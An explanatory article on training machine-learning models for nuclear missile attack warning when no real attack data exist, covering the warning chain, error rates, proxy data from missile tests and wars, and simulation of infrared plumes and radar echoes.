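# Training nuclear attack detection models without real attack data

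## What must a nuclear attack detector recognise, and why are there no examples to learn from?

Nuclear attack warning means finding out, in time to act, that another state has launched nuclear weapons or is about to. A detection model is a computer program that uses data from warning sensors or intelligence sources to estimate whether this is happening. Engineers can write such a program as fixed if-then rules, and nuclear forces have used that sort of automation for decades. A machine-learning model instead derives its rules from a large collection of past examples, and no such collection exists for nuclear attacks. No state has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another. In the only two nuclear attacks in history, in August 1945, the United States dropped the weapons from aircraft, so there was no data on the rocket exhaust that satellites detect or the warheads that radars track through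 space.

Developers have to train such a model on substitutes for real attack data: recordings of missile tests and of conventional missiles fired in wars, simulated sensor scenes, and attacks invented by planners. How good a substitute needs to be depends on what the model has to recognise, and a warning system has to recognise several quite different things.

### The warning chain

Most of the public detail concerns the American system. One useful source is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The command released it with redactions in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. He notes that newer orders may have replaced it, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

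Satellites are the first sensors to detect a missile attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but its motors burn for only the first three to five minutes. During those minutes, its plume of hot exhaust is very bright in the infrared. The satellites of the Defense Support Program, the first of which the United States launched in 1970, were spinning cylinders with an infrared telescope pointing off to one side of the axis. Day (2026) explains in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside a payload container* that each turn swept the telescope across the face of the Earth, so that operators could spot the exhaust and plot the missile's course. Fakti.bg's *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III are no longer operational* puts the rate at about six sweeps a minute, which gives about two dozen observations of a motor that burns for four minutes. In order,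 those observations form a curve of brightness over time. Engineers call the pattern that an object leaves in a sensor its signature, and the brightness curve is the most important signature at this stage.

Then the motor burns out and the plume disappears. One or more warheads coast through space, perhaps among decoys, which the missile releases so that the defender will mistake them for warheads. Long-range radars detect these objects minutes later, once they rise above the radars' horizon. The 2011 instruction lists such radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among others. A radar measures an object's position and speed, from which a computer can estimate where it came from and where it will land.

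In the last step, crews at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for aerospace warning, put the reports together, judge whether they are valid and warn both governments. Hayes says they rely on "dual phenomenology", which means checking infrared satellite reports against a sensor that works on different physics, typically a radar, because whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Separate instruments in space look for nuclear explosions, but they can confirm an attack only after the first weapon has gone off.

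All of this is tactical warning, the detection of missiles already launched. Strategic warning is a judgement, based on intelligence indicators, that a state is preparing an attack. Sources use these terms differently. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, put the detection of launches by sensors under strategic warning, and Hayes complains that the 2011 instruction conflates the two ideas. The distinction is worth keeping for machine learning because the two judgements draw on different data, with different gaps.

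### Learning from labelled examples

Engineers usually build a detector by supervised classification, in which a model learns to assign labels from examples that are already labelled. To distinguish rocket launches from other heat sources, for example, they gather thousands of infrared recordings and label each one "launch" or "no launch". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns a recording into a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are useless. The training procedure compares each score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection until the errors stop shrinking. The engineers then choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, and test the model on recordings they left out of the training.

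Such a model can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. A missed detection is a failure to report a real attack, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that do not set off the alarm. For a given model, lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. According to the 2011 instruction, warning in general has a similar limit. Commanders can adjust how many anomalous reports they get, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

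Where to set the threshold depends on which error one fears most. Commanders within range of short-range missiles have very little time, so under the instruction they accept more false reports in exchange for speed, while warning of an attack on North America must be as unambiguous as the system can make it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that American officials worry most about a false alarm, whereas Chinese officials worry more about missing a sudden disarming strike, because they doubt their early warning would detect one.

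Choosing a threshold sensibly requires knowing both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Decades of peacetime recordings can show how often a model raises a false alarm, but measuring how often it misses an attack requires data from real attacks, and none are available. Overall accuracy, the figure most people ask for, hides this problem, because a program that answered "no attack" every day would have been right on each of the roughly 20,000 days between the launch of the first Defense Support Program satellite and the retirement of the last. To establish with 95 percent confidence that a model misses fewer than one attack in a hundred, one would have to test it on about 300 independent real attacks and see it detect them all, because a model that missed exactly one in a hundred would still have about a 5 percent chance of detecting all 300 (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about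 0.05).

Simulated attacks can stand in for the missing real ones, but a test result only estimates how well a model will do on further cases of the same kind as the test cases. If one simulator produced both the training attacks and the test attacks, a score of 99 percent means that the model should recognise about 99 percent of the attacks that simulator generates. Real attacks may differ from the simulated ones, and the test provides no evidence about whether they do. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift.

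### Launches, raids and intentions

How much the lack of examples matters depends on the task. Of the three tasks a warning model might take on, detecting a single launch has the most real examples. States test missiles and put satellites into orbit, and they have fired ballistic missiles at each other in conventional wars. As Albon (2026) recounts in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, the Defense Support Program detected launches in Iraq in 1991. Its sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which is useful for training because a model needs many examples of heat sources that are not rockets. The 2011 instruction names aurora, solar glare and interference as other sources of confusion. An infrared satellite detects the motor, not the payload, so a missile with a nuclear warhead looks much like the same missile without one. Test launches are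 therefore decent examples for a launch detector, but no launch detector can tell from the plume alone whether an attack is nuclear.

Characterising a mass raid is a different task, which requires working out how many missiles are in the air, of what types, from where and towards what, and which of the objects that separate from them are warheads. A raid also has properties that no single launch has. Plumes crowd together in the field of view, and so do the objects that follow them. The order in which the missiles are launched carries information about what the attacker is trying to destroy. The warning system may itself be under attack, and the 2011 instruction provides for this. Under it, peacetime sensor messages travel mainly over fast links that are not built to survive an attack, with slower survivable links as a backup, and the most durable parts of the system are expected to lose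 performance gradually as conditions worsen. In a real raid, a model trained on peacetime traffic could therefore receive late and patchy inputs just when the pattern in them was new. The training set for single missiles may be large, but no one has recordings of a nuclear raid.

Data for strategic warning are even scarcer. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. They are discussing decision-support systems, programs that help leaders judge what an adversary intends. Their claim does not extend to missile launches, on which data do exist.

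They see problems beyond the lack of examples. Intelligence services can follow a large mobilisation, but they want to predict a decision that leaders may not have made yet. Preparations are also ambiguous. A state readying its forces to strike first may look just like one that fears a first strike and wants to be able to fire before the enemy's missiles land. Analysts who write rules for a warning program do not know which indicators to include, and a learning system has too few cases to find them. The three authors conclude that such a system could at best flag behaviour outside the norm.

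No nuclear power has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons, so a model has no direct examples to learn from. Past nuclear crises all ended without nuclear use, so they supply only examples of "no attack". Conventional surprise attacks show how armies mobilise, which is the part of the preparation that intelligence services can already watch. The bombings of August 1945 could count as one positive case, but they came near the end of a long war, from the only state that had the bomb, against an enemy that could not respond in kind. It is hard to see what a model could learn from them about two nuclear powers watching each other.

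The Soviet Union tried to build something like this anyway. Its security service, the KGB, developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces with the United States and tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to feed it information that agreed with what the leadership already believed, and its assessments then reinforced the leadership's fears. Bad inputs can spoil any model, but in this case there was also no past attack to check the output against.

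### What is public in 2026, and what is secret

Nobody outside the governments concerned can say how much machine learning their warning systems now use. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, called AI "central" to modernising US nuclear command systems, but insisted that people would still make the final decision on nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues cite this statement and AI companies' work with American nuclear laboratories as grounds to assume that warning systems will use AI to combine data from several sensors, in the hope of reducing false alarms and better distinguishing warheads from decoys. This inference is reasonable, and they make clear that it is not established fact.

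The most concrete public document is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms. Proposals are due by 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should show results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. The unit says existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart, which is one of the difficulties of a mass raid. Vendors must document their training and test data, along with the "generation procedures", so that the government can evaluate them. The ability to generate or use synthetic data, which comes from a simulator or a generative model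 instead of a sensor, counts in a vendor's favour.

None of this shows that a learned model is used in the nuclear warning chain. The request covers space and missile threats in general. Military Times reported on it in September and discussed it in the context of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where overworked crews have to decide quickly which incoming missiles to use their scarce interceptors on.

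The sensors are changing at the same time. Albon reports that the last two Defense Support Program satellites took part in a military exercise in early September 2026, after which their operators moved them to a graveyard orbit. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, has been working for years, and the Space Force expects to launch the first satellites of the next generation within months. The old satellites' half-century of recordings came from instruments that are no longer in use. Signatures in data from the new satellites will differ somewhat from those in a model's archival training data, even if the missiles have not changed.

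Governments classify their operational training sets and usually their test results, so outsiders cannot find out whether anyone has trained a model on those archives. The Defense Innovation Unit asks vendors to demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, but the firms it chooses must assign staff with Top Secret clearances, so outsiders may at most learn how a product did in the demonstration. Some people in the field criticise this secrecy. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* calls for an end to the "outmoded reflex" of classifying anything to do with the detection of nuclear explosions.

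The evidence on how well such models work therefore comes mostly from published research on similar sensors and tasks. If academic researchers find a weakness in a model they trained on simulated infrared images, a military laboratory might have fixed the same weakness long ago with better data, or might still have it without knowing, since secrecy also keeps out the people who would look for it. This uncertainty is large for launch detection, because the classified archives must be far richer than the open literature. It is smaller for raids and strategic warning, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack for even a secret archive to record.

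## What can missile tests and wartime launches teach a detector?

Recordings of missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars are the closest thing to recordings of a nuclear missile attack. They are proxy data, meaning real measurements of events that resemble a nuclear attack.

American warning crews tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in the two years to July 2025, according to a general cited in Grim (2025), *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*. Missile-warning satellites also detect harmless events such as explosions, fires and plane crashes (CSIS, *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*). Suppose there were 30,000 of these harmless events in those two years. A model with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have raised 300 false alarms, about three a week.

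A recording needs a label before it can be used as a training example, and the label should not come from the detector that engineers want to improve, or the new model will learn the old one's mistakes. According to the US Space Force, its SBIRS satellites send the ground both raw infrared data and the events that their onboard processors detect. An archive of only those events would omit any launches the processors missed. With the raw data, engineers can search for a launch they later learned about from another source.

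### Test launches and the NFIRE satellite

A state's own missile tests give the best labels because the testers know the missile type, launch time and planned path. The missile also radios back telemetry, which is measurements of its motors, steering and acceleration, so engineers can match each change in the plume's brightness to what the motor was doing at that moment.

Warning satellites usually observe a missile from so far away that it is only a point of light. In April 2007, the US Missile Defense Agency put a research satellite, the Near Field Infrared Experiment (NFIRE), into an orbit 425 kilometres up to observe a missile at close range and learn how to tell its exhaust plume from the rocket body. An interceptor chasing a missile under power can follow the plume, which is much larger and brighter, but it has to hit the body, so its homing program must eventually switch its aim. The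 agency's *Near Field InfraRed Experiment (NFIRE)* (2013) lists three cameras for studying this problem, one for short and medium infrared wavelengths, one for long infrared and one for visible light. Hot exhaust shows up best at the shorter infrared wavelengths, while a cooler rocket body gives off most of its radiation at longer ones.

On 23 August 2007 the agency launched a modified Minuteman II, a retired intercontinental missile, from Vandenberg in California. SpaceNews reported that the missile passed within 3.5 kilometres of the satellite, and that the exercise cost about $25 million and had been postponed twice because of software trouble. The agency had originally planned to get closer by releasing a sensor on an interceptor's kill vehicle, which its officials acknowledged would probably have hit the missile, but it dropped this plan in 2004. It launched a second Minuteman II in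 September 2008. In *Vandenberg supports missile defense tracking test*, Geoffroy quotes a project manager who said the team wanted the missile as close as possible to the satellite while its third stage was burning. There were no further dedicated targets, so the $300 million programme produced two planned close-range recordings of a long-range missile, both at night.

NFIRE's other work may have been more useful for warning. The satellite lasted eight years instead of the planned one or two, and it measured how clouds, aurora, land and sea look in the infrared, by day and night and in different seasons. Engineers also reprogrammed it to take short-wave infrared images in rapid succession. According to the agency's final fact sheet, *Near Field InfraRed Experiment (NFIRE)* (2016), these recordings demonstrated that a sensor could detect a launch early, through sunlit clouds. The agency's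 releases and fact sheets don't include plume measurements, error rates or the number of launches behind that claim. The agency does say it used the data to check and update its simulations, which is probably the main way so few launches could affect a detector.

### Other states' tests

When another state tests a missile, observers have to infer the label from the launch site, flight path, radar tracks and any announcement by the tester. According to CSIS, the US military's National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of infrared and electromagnetic signatures for the world's missiles and aircraft. The catalogue is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its missile types are represented by only one or two launches.

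Agreements between states make the labelling easier. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia took over the commitment. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 calls for its members to announce ballistic missile and space launches to one another, but China, Iran and North Korea did not join. Notice does not always reach the people who need it. In 1995, Russian crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that they had not been told about. Notice makes a test's label reliable, but it also makes the test less like an attack because everyone knows that the launch is coming.

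Telemetry is more informative than a launch notification because it records what each stage was doing second by second. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, gave the United States and Russia telemetry from nearly all of each other's long-range tests. Its successor, New START, reduced this to at most five launches a year on each side. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded with measures of its own (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). American developers therefore lost this source of labels for Russian signatures. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that there were no active negotiations on new limits. Russia offered to keep to the old limits if the United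 States did the same (Wolf, 2026), but limiting the number of weapons would not restore the exchange of telemetry.

Even with full cooperation, the testing state chooses what others see. It can encrypt its telemetry, fly a dummy payload and keep its best decoys in storage. North Korea has fired long-range missiles almost straight up to land in the sea nearby, giving observers a real plume on a path that no attack would follow. The Missile Defense Agency's *Missile Defense Data Collection Experiment Successfully Completed* (2008) says the second NFIRE target carried a "simplified target payload". A foreign satellite overhead that night could have recorded a Minuteman's motors very well without capturing anything about its warheads. A state may also replace the missile later, leaving observers with recordings of a weapon it no longer uses.

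### Rockets to orbit

One advantage of space launches is that anyone can check the labels. *The Rogue alpha and beta mission* (Pack, Thiyanaratnam and colleagues, 2023) describes how two satellites, each weighing under four kilograms, recorded eight launches between 2020 and 2022. The team took the times and places from public schedules and checked the recordings against launch videos, some of which display the rocket's speed and altitude. For example, a Soyuz dimmed 127 seconds after lift-off, and the onboard video showed its boosters separating at about that time.

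The recordings also show how much detection depends on the background. At night, or against black space above the horizon, the team could often make a rocket stand out just by subtracting each image from the next. In daylight, with cloud behind the rocket, they first had to align the images precisely, because the satellite's motion made the clouds appear to move. One Falcon 9 came out of the cloud about half a minute after lift-off, at an altitude of 2.5 kilometres. The satellite followed it for about 100 seconds, until the rocket disappeared against overexposed high cloud just before its main engines shut down. For an Atlas V, the team shortened the exposure to two thousandths of a second to keep sunlit cloud from saturating the image. With that setting, they lost the rocket two minutes into the flight, just after its solid boosters dropped off.

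All eight were large space rockets, whose signatures differ from those of missiles. One Falcon upper stage was still visible more than eight minutes after lift-off, whereas an intercontinental missile finishes burning within about five. Most of the eight burned kerosene. Only the Atlas had solid motors, the type used in the American Minuteman and Trident missiles. The Long March 2F comes from the same family as China's DF-5 intercontinental missile and burns similar liquid propellants, but the satellite detected only its faint second stage.

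### Missiles fired in war

Wartime launches follow no published schedule, and their labels are less reliable. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq’s Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* compares eight counts, ranging from 81 to 97, of the missiles Iraq fired at coalition countries and Israel in 1991. The highest comes from US Space Command, which counted launches in infrared data from the Defense Support Program satellites. The department's investigators counted 88 missiles that came down in or near the target countries. Missiles that failed soon after launch could account for the difference, so both figures may be right. Someone training a launch detector needs the higher count, because a missile that breaks up after a minute has still produced a plume. The investigators also found a list of 344 missiles, compiled from operational reports by a junior officer who included every version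 because they didn't know which were correct.

The false alarms of that war are also useful training data, because peacetime produces few harmless events that look so much like a launch. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 and attributes most of them to misread infrared detections, since bombs, flares and burning ammunition stores also give off sudden heat. But of five false alarms in the last week of December 1990, three were real Iraqi test launches, which crews had detected correctly but mistaken for attacks. Labeling all five "no launch" would teach the model to ignore missiles. Reports from the ground can also be wrong. On 18 January an army document credited a Patriot battery with the war's first Scud interception, but the battery had fired at a false target produced by stray electronic signals.

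Russia's war against Ukraine has produced many more launches, but the sources define "ballistic missile" differently. Ukrinform's *Zelensky* (2025) reports the president's count of about 770 ballistic missiles so far that year, plus more than 50 air-launched Kinzhals. For January 2026, the Kyiv Post gives 91 and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung about 76. Between a quarter and a third of the 91 were old anti-aircraft missiles that Russia fired at ground targets. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the Ukrainian air force also groups ballistic missiles with several other weapons that descend on a similar path, including Kinzhals and the Kh-22, another air-launched missile. That grouping makes sense for air defense, but in a satellite's training set it would put very different plumes under one label.

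Iran's attacks provide launches in large numbers, which no test range does. The Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026) estimates from official statements and media reports that Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and 180 to 200 in October 2024. It estimates 550 to 570 for June 2025, when Iran also attacked an American base in Qatar, and more than 1,400 for the war of 28 February to 8 April 2026, when Iran attacked targets across the region. JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Launches Have Fallen Sharply Since Start of War, Data Shows* puts the total for the first day of that war at 428.

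Far fewer missiles were in the air at once. TRT World's *A numbers game in the sky* (2026) describes an opening salvo of about 30 missiles, with a second wave 18 minutes later. Israel National News' *396 attacks from Iran since the war began* cites an Israeli institute's interim count of about 570 missiles entering Israel in more than 396 waves of attack. That averages fewer than two missiles per wave, although some waves may have consisted only of drones.

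The heavier salvos changed how American crews work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* reports that missile launches had mostly come one at a time. One operator checked the trajectory and flight profile behind each alert and a second confirmed them, and crews kept to this procedure in April 2024 as the alerts accumulated. Afterwards they used the data to build new training scenarios and pressed for software changes. In the magazine's *‘Even Better’*, an officer says that data quality and warning times were much better in October, and that his centre had removed bottlenecks so that it could record far more events. This suggests that its April recordings are incomplete.

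This is the best public evidence that recordings of one salvo help with the next. But it comes from people praising their own work, and it concerns human crews. The same country also launched both attacks against the same target, only six months apart.

### Conditions the recordings cover

Missile tests and wartime launches reproduce some features of a nuclear attack but not others. Testers can wait for suitable weather and usually launch from the same few sites. Wartime launches can come by surprise and in large numbers, but most involve missiles whose motors burn for less time than an intercontinental missile's. Wartime data can also be unintentionally skewed. PBS notes that more than 80 percent of the 1991 Scud launches took place at night, when there are no sunlit clouds to confuse a sensor.

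| Condition in a nuclear attack | Test launches | Space launches | Wartime launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range motors | Yes | Similar, but often longer burns | Rarely |
| Many missiles at once | No, one or a few | No | Tens at a time |
| No advance notice | Seldom | No | Yes, though crews often expect an attack |
| Sunlit cloud | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, but few in 1991 |
| Unfamiliar launch point | Seldom | No | Yes, from mobile launchers |
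| Launch from a submarine | A few a year, in announced areas | Almost never | No |
| Warheads among realistic decoys | Only if the tester allows it | No | Rarely |
| Warning system under attack | No | No | At most in part |

The table makes the data look somewhat more complete than they are, because it treats each condition separately. Archives may well include a submarine launch, a launch through sunlit cloud and a salvo of 30 missiles, but not 30 submarine-launched missiles rising through sunlit cloud from unexpected locations.

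If most long-range launches in the training set come from a few test ranges, a model that receives coordinates can perform well by learning where the ranges are. It would then give a low score to the same missile launched from an operational silo. Engineers can withhold the coordinates, but the model may still infer the site from the terrain, the direction of flight and the usual hour of launch.

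### How far the physics carries over

There is still a strong case for using proxies, because the plume comes from the motor, not the payload. During powered flight, the only effect of a heavier warhead that a satellite could notice is slightly slower acceleration. For the narrow task of recognising that a long-range missile has taken off, a test launch is therefore nearly equivalent to an attack launch of the same missile. Test launches of American missiles are among the best examples available, but an American detector most needs to recognise Russian and Chinese missiles, for which the labels are poorer.

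The argument is weaker for a raid of many missiles, because the physics of a single plume does not help a model handle crowded scenes and patchy data. The Iranian salvos provide the only large set of real recordings relevant to this problem. *From Iran to Golden Dome* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) reports that American officers are studying the salvos for the planned Golden Dome missile shield, but expect China or Russia to be able to fire far more missiles.

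Those salvos can be weaker evidence of a detector's reliability than their size suggests. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent would take about 300 independent attacks. The 1,400 missiles of 2026 far exceed that number, but they came from one country's arsenal, in one region, over six weeks. A weakness that made a model miss one of them could make it miss many others, so for some purposes they count as a single example.

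Developers can measure part of this problem by leaving a whole war out of the training data. They would train the model on every recording except Iran's, test it on Iran's launches, and then do the same with Ukraine or a particular test range. If the miss rate rises sharply each time, the model has learned the particular launches in its training set and will probably do badly on new ones. Nobody has published such a test on warning-satellite data, and the archives it would require are classified. Even a government that holds them has no recording of a nuclear raid to test on, so its engineers have to create the sensor data for that case.

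## How are infrared and radar views of a missile attack simulated?

To simulate what an infrared satellite would record during a missile attack, engineers use a missile's design and flight path to calculate the numbers the satellite's camera would send to the ground. They work out how much infrared light the missile's exhaust plume gives off, how much of it gets through the atmosphere, what the clouds and ground behind the plume look like, and how the camera alters the picture. Because they choose where every missile is, they know the correct label for every pixel, which is rarely true of a real recording. They can also include as many missiles as they like.

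Each step uses the results of the one before it, including any errors. When the missile belongs to another state, the first steps involve the most guesswork.

### From the motor to the plume

The first program calculates the missile's altitude, speed and direction at each moment from its mass, the thrust and burn time of each stage, and the way it steers. Radars can measure a foreign missile's path during a test, but the path alone is not enough to work out the motor's thrust, because acceleration depends mainly on the ratio of thrust to mass. A heavy missile with a powerful motor can fly the same path as a light one with a weaker motor, but the more powerful motor burns more propellant per second and usually makes a brighter plume.

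A motor model then calculates the temperature, pressure and composition of the gas leaving the nozzle. Its inputs are the propellant recipe, the combustion chamber pressure and the nozzle shape. Analysts can estimate a foreign nozzle's size from photographs, but without inside information they have to guess the exact recipe and the pressure. The recipe matters because many solid propellants contain powdered aluminium, which burns to droplets of aluminium oxide. These droplets can make up about 30 percent of the exhaust by mass, and they glow and scatter light.

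The exhaust also contains unburnt carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which catch fire when they mix with the surrounding air. This afterburning heats the plume and produces more carbon dioxide and water vapour, the two gases that give off most of its infrared light. The effect is strongest in roughly the lowest 20 kilometres, where oxygen is plentiful. Higher up, the plume spreads out in the thin air. A flow program models these changes by dividing the space around the missile into small cells and calculating the temperature, pressure and composition of the gas in each. Its inputs are the results of the first two programs and assumptions about turbulence and the speed of the chemical reactions, which are uncertain even for a missile whose design is fully known. The calculation is slow, so engineers can run it for a limited set of altitudes and speeds and interpolate between them.

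The next step turns hot gas into light. Along any line of sight through the plume, every bit of gas adds some light, and the gas in front of it absorbs part of that light. At a given wavelength, and leaving out scattering, the radiance L that emerges towards the sensor is

L = L₀ e^(−u(0)) + ∫₀^S κ(s) B(T(s)) e^(−u(s)) ds, with u(s) = ∫ₛ^S κ(s′) ds′

Here s is the distance along the line, from the far side of the plume (0) to the near side (S). L₀ is the light that enters from behind, κ is the absorption per metre, and B is the radiance of a perfect emitter at the gas temperature T. The factor e^(−u(s)) is the fraction of the light from point s that gets out of the plume. If the plume is uniform in temperature and composition and no light enters from behind, the formula reduces to L = B(1 − e^(−κS)). In a thin plume, doubling the amount of carbon dioxide then nearly doubles the brightness.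 In a thick plume, it hardly changes the brightness, which depends almost entirely on temperature because almost none of the light from the far side gets out. A wrong guess about the propellant can therefore matter a great deal at one altitude and very little at another.

The plume's intensity is its radiance added up over its visible area and the sensor's band of wavelengths. It is the power that the plume sends out in a given direction per unit of solid angle, measured in watts per steradian.

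Researchers outside a missile programme have simulated missiles' infrared signatures. Jiang and Long (2020), writing in a Chinese journal, simulated the exhaust of India's Agni-II missile at launch and the hot gas around its warhead at re-entry. They offered the results as a reference for early warning and missile defence. Checking such simulations against a real launch is harder. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling and simulation of infrared radiation from rocket plume at boosting stage*, compared a simulated intensity curve with one measured by a satellite and found "high similarity". This is encouraging, but one matching curve cannot rule out errors that cancel out, such as a simulated plume that is both too hot and too thin.

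### Atmosphere, clouds and ground

Hot carbon dioxide in the missile's plume emits strongly at wavelengths near 4.3 micrometres, which carbon dioxide in the air also absorbs strongly. As Liu (2021) explains, radiation from the ground in this band hardly reaches a satellite, so the plume appears against a dark background. Some of the plume's light gets through because hot carbon dioxide emits over a wider range of wavelengths than cold carbon dioxide absorbs, and because the missile soon climbs above most of the air. To detect the missile at lower altitudes, a sensor must use wavelengths that the air absorbs less, but it then also picks up sunlit clouds and ground.

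The atmospheric program takes in temperature, humidity, the positions of the sun and satellite, and the missile's altitude. It calculates the transmittance (the fraction of light that gets through the air) and the light that the air itself adds. None of these inputs depends on secret facts about the missile. Engineers can't know the weather on the day of an attack, but they can simulate many kinds.

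One simulator, the Air Force Institute of Technology's Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool (ASSET), builds the background from an image of the Earth's surface. It calculates the sunlight that each part of the surface reflects and the heat that it radiates. It then reduces both according to the atmosphere's transmittance, the fraction of radiation that gets through, and adds the glow of the air. For clouds, it has used flat layers cut from satellite images, and the user sets each layer's height, thickness, drift speed and reflectivity.

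Flat cloud layers work well enough for one satellite with a coarse view. But a low satellite records finer detail, so ASSET's users had to rescale the cloud image for it, and the clouds then no longer matched those seen from a high satellite. *Deterministic Global 3D Fractal Cloud Model for Synthetic Scene Generation* (2024) describes a replacement based partly on a method from the video game Horizon Zero Dawn. Weather files determine where clouds form and how the wind stretches them, and fractal functions, which repeat a random pattern at smaller and smaller scales, add the detail. The program takes about 0.7 seconds per cloud type. To save time, it leaves out the repeated scattering of light inside a cloud, and it takes cloud-top temperatures from a standard atmosphere instead of that day's weather.

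Its developers compared the brightness of simulated cloud tops with images from the weather satellite GOES-16 and found similar distributions in visible, near-infrared and long-wave infrared light. Rocket plumes are brightest in the short and middle infrared, between the last two of these bands, so the comparison leaves out the wavelengths that matter most for missile warning. Matching brightness distributions are also weak evidence that simulated cloud edges move and flicker realistically, and a detector might mistake a moving, flickering edge for a launch.

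### From light to pixel values

The last program simulates the camera. *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors* (Fernandez, 2019) describes how ASSET does this. ASSET blurs the image, because no telescope focuses a point of light to a perfect point, and adds the infrared glow of the telescope's own warm parts. For each pixel, it multiplies the photon arrival rate by the exposure time and by the fraction of photons that the detector converts into electrons, which gives the average number of electrons collected. Photons arrive irregularly, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average typically varies by about √N from frame to frame, and ASSET draws a random number with that spread.

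It then adds the electrons that heat releases in the detector even in the dark, small fixed differences between pixels, and noise from the electronics. Finally, it rounds each value to a whole number and caps it at the pixel's maximum, so a bright cloud can hide a plume in an overexposed image.

The satellite also moves, so the program shifts the view slightly between frames to imitate the drift and vibration that Pack and colleagues had to correct for in their rocket recordings. Developers usually know their own camera well, so this step involves less guesswork than simulating the plume. They know less before the satellite launches, when they have only its specifications and laboratory measurements.

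### A plume seen from 36,000 kilometres

The irradiance, meaning the power that reaches each square metre of the sensor's aperture, is

E = I × τ / R²

where I is the plume's intensity, τ is the transmittance and R is the distance. Take an invented plume of one million watts per steradian, seen from 36,000 kilometres, roughly the height of a geostationary satellite, through air that lets half the light through. In metres, R² is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, so E is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per square metre, less than half a billionth of a watt.

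If the camera and the background together produce noise of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ watts per square metre in each frame, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 19. Distance adds little uncertainty, because the engineers can calculate its effect exactly from geometry. For example, a missile near the edge of the satellite's view would be about 41,700 kilometres away, which lowers the irradiance by about a quarter.

An error in the assumed intensity, however, can make a detector almost useless. If the real plume is only half as bright as the engineers assumed, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to just under 10. Suppose they had set the alarm threshold at 12 to avoid false alarms from flickering clouds. In the simulation, the detector would catch practically every plume in every frame. If the noise follows a bell curve, it would catch the real plume in only about 1 percent of frames. No test on the simulated data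 would reveal the problem, because that data contains the same wrong brightness.

Dimming the plume lowers the ratio less when most of the noise comes from the irregular arrival of the plume's own photons. That noise shrinks as the plume gets dimmer, so the ratio falls only with the square root of the intensity, from 19 to about 14, and the detector still works. But when a faint plume is in front of a sunlit cloud, most of the noise usually comes from other sources, as in the first case. If a pixel covers one square kilometre of cloud, and each square metre sends one watt per steradian towards the satellite in the sensor's band, the cloud in that pixel has the same intensity as the entire brighter plume. Shifting the camera by half a pixel at the cloud's edge could change the signal by half a million watts per steradian, as much as the dimmer plume.

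Engineers can train the model on a range of intensities instead of a single value, but they have to guess the range. Those with access to the classified American catalogue of missile signatures may be able to guess it much better than outsiders can, at least for missiles that other states have tested.

### Radar echoes

Radar simulation has the same structure. If a radar transmits power P and uses the same antenna to send and receive, the power of the echo is

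Pᵣ = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

where G is the antenna gain, a measure of how tightly the antenna concentrates its beam, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. The distance appears to the fourth power because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The remaining term, σ, is the radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly the object reflects radar waves towards the receiver. The operator knows everything about the radar itself, so for a foreign warhead the guesswork is mostly in σ.

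Engineers compute σ from a three-dimensional model of the object. When the wavelength is much shorter than the object, a program can divide the surface into small flat pieces, add up the reflections from each and correct for sharp edges. Some early-warning radars use wavelengths of about 70 centimetres, which is not much shorter than a warhead, so this method becomes inaccurate and the program has to solve the full equations for electromagnetic waves. Both methods need the warhead's shape, including the curvature of its nose, and its surface materials. A smooth cone can reflect thousands of times more when seen from the side than from the front, where it reflects very little.

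If an object's real radar cross-section is a tenth of the assumed one, its echo is ten times weaker, and the radar's detection range falls by a factor of about 1.8, the fourth root of ten. A radar that engineers expected to detect a warhead at 4,000 kilometres would detect it at about 2,250, which gives about four minutes less warning if the warhead is approaching at seven kilometres a second.

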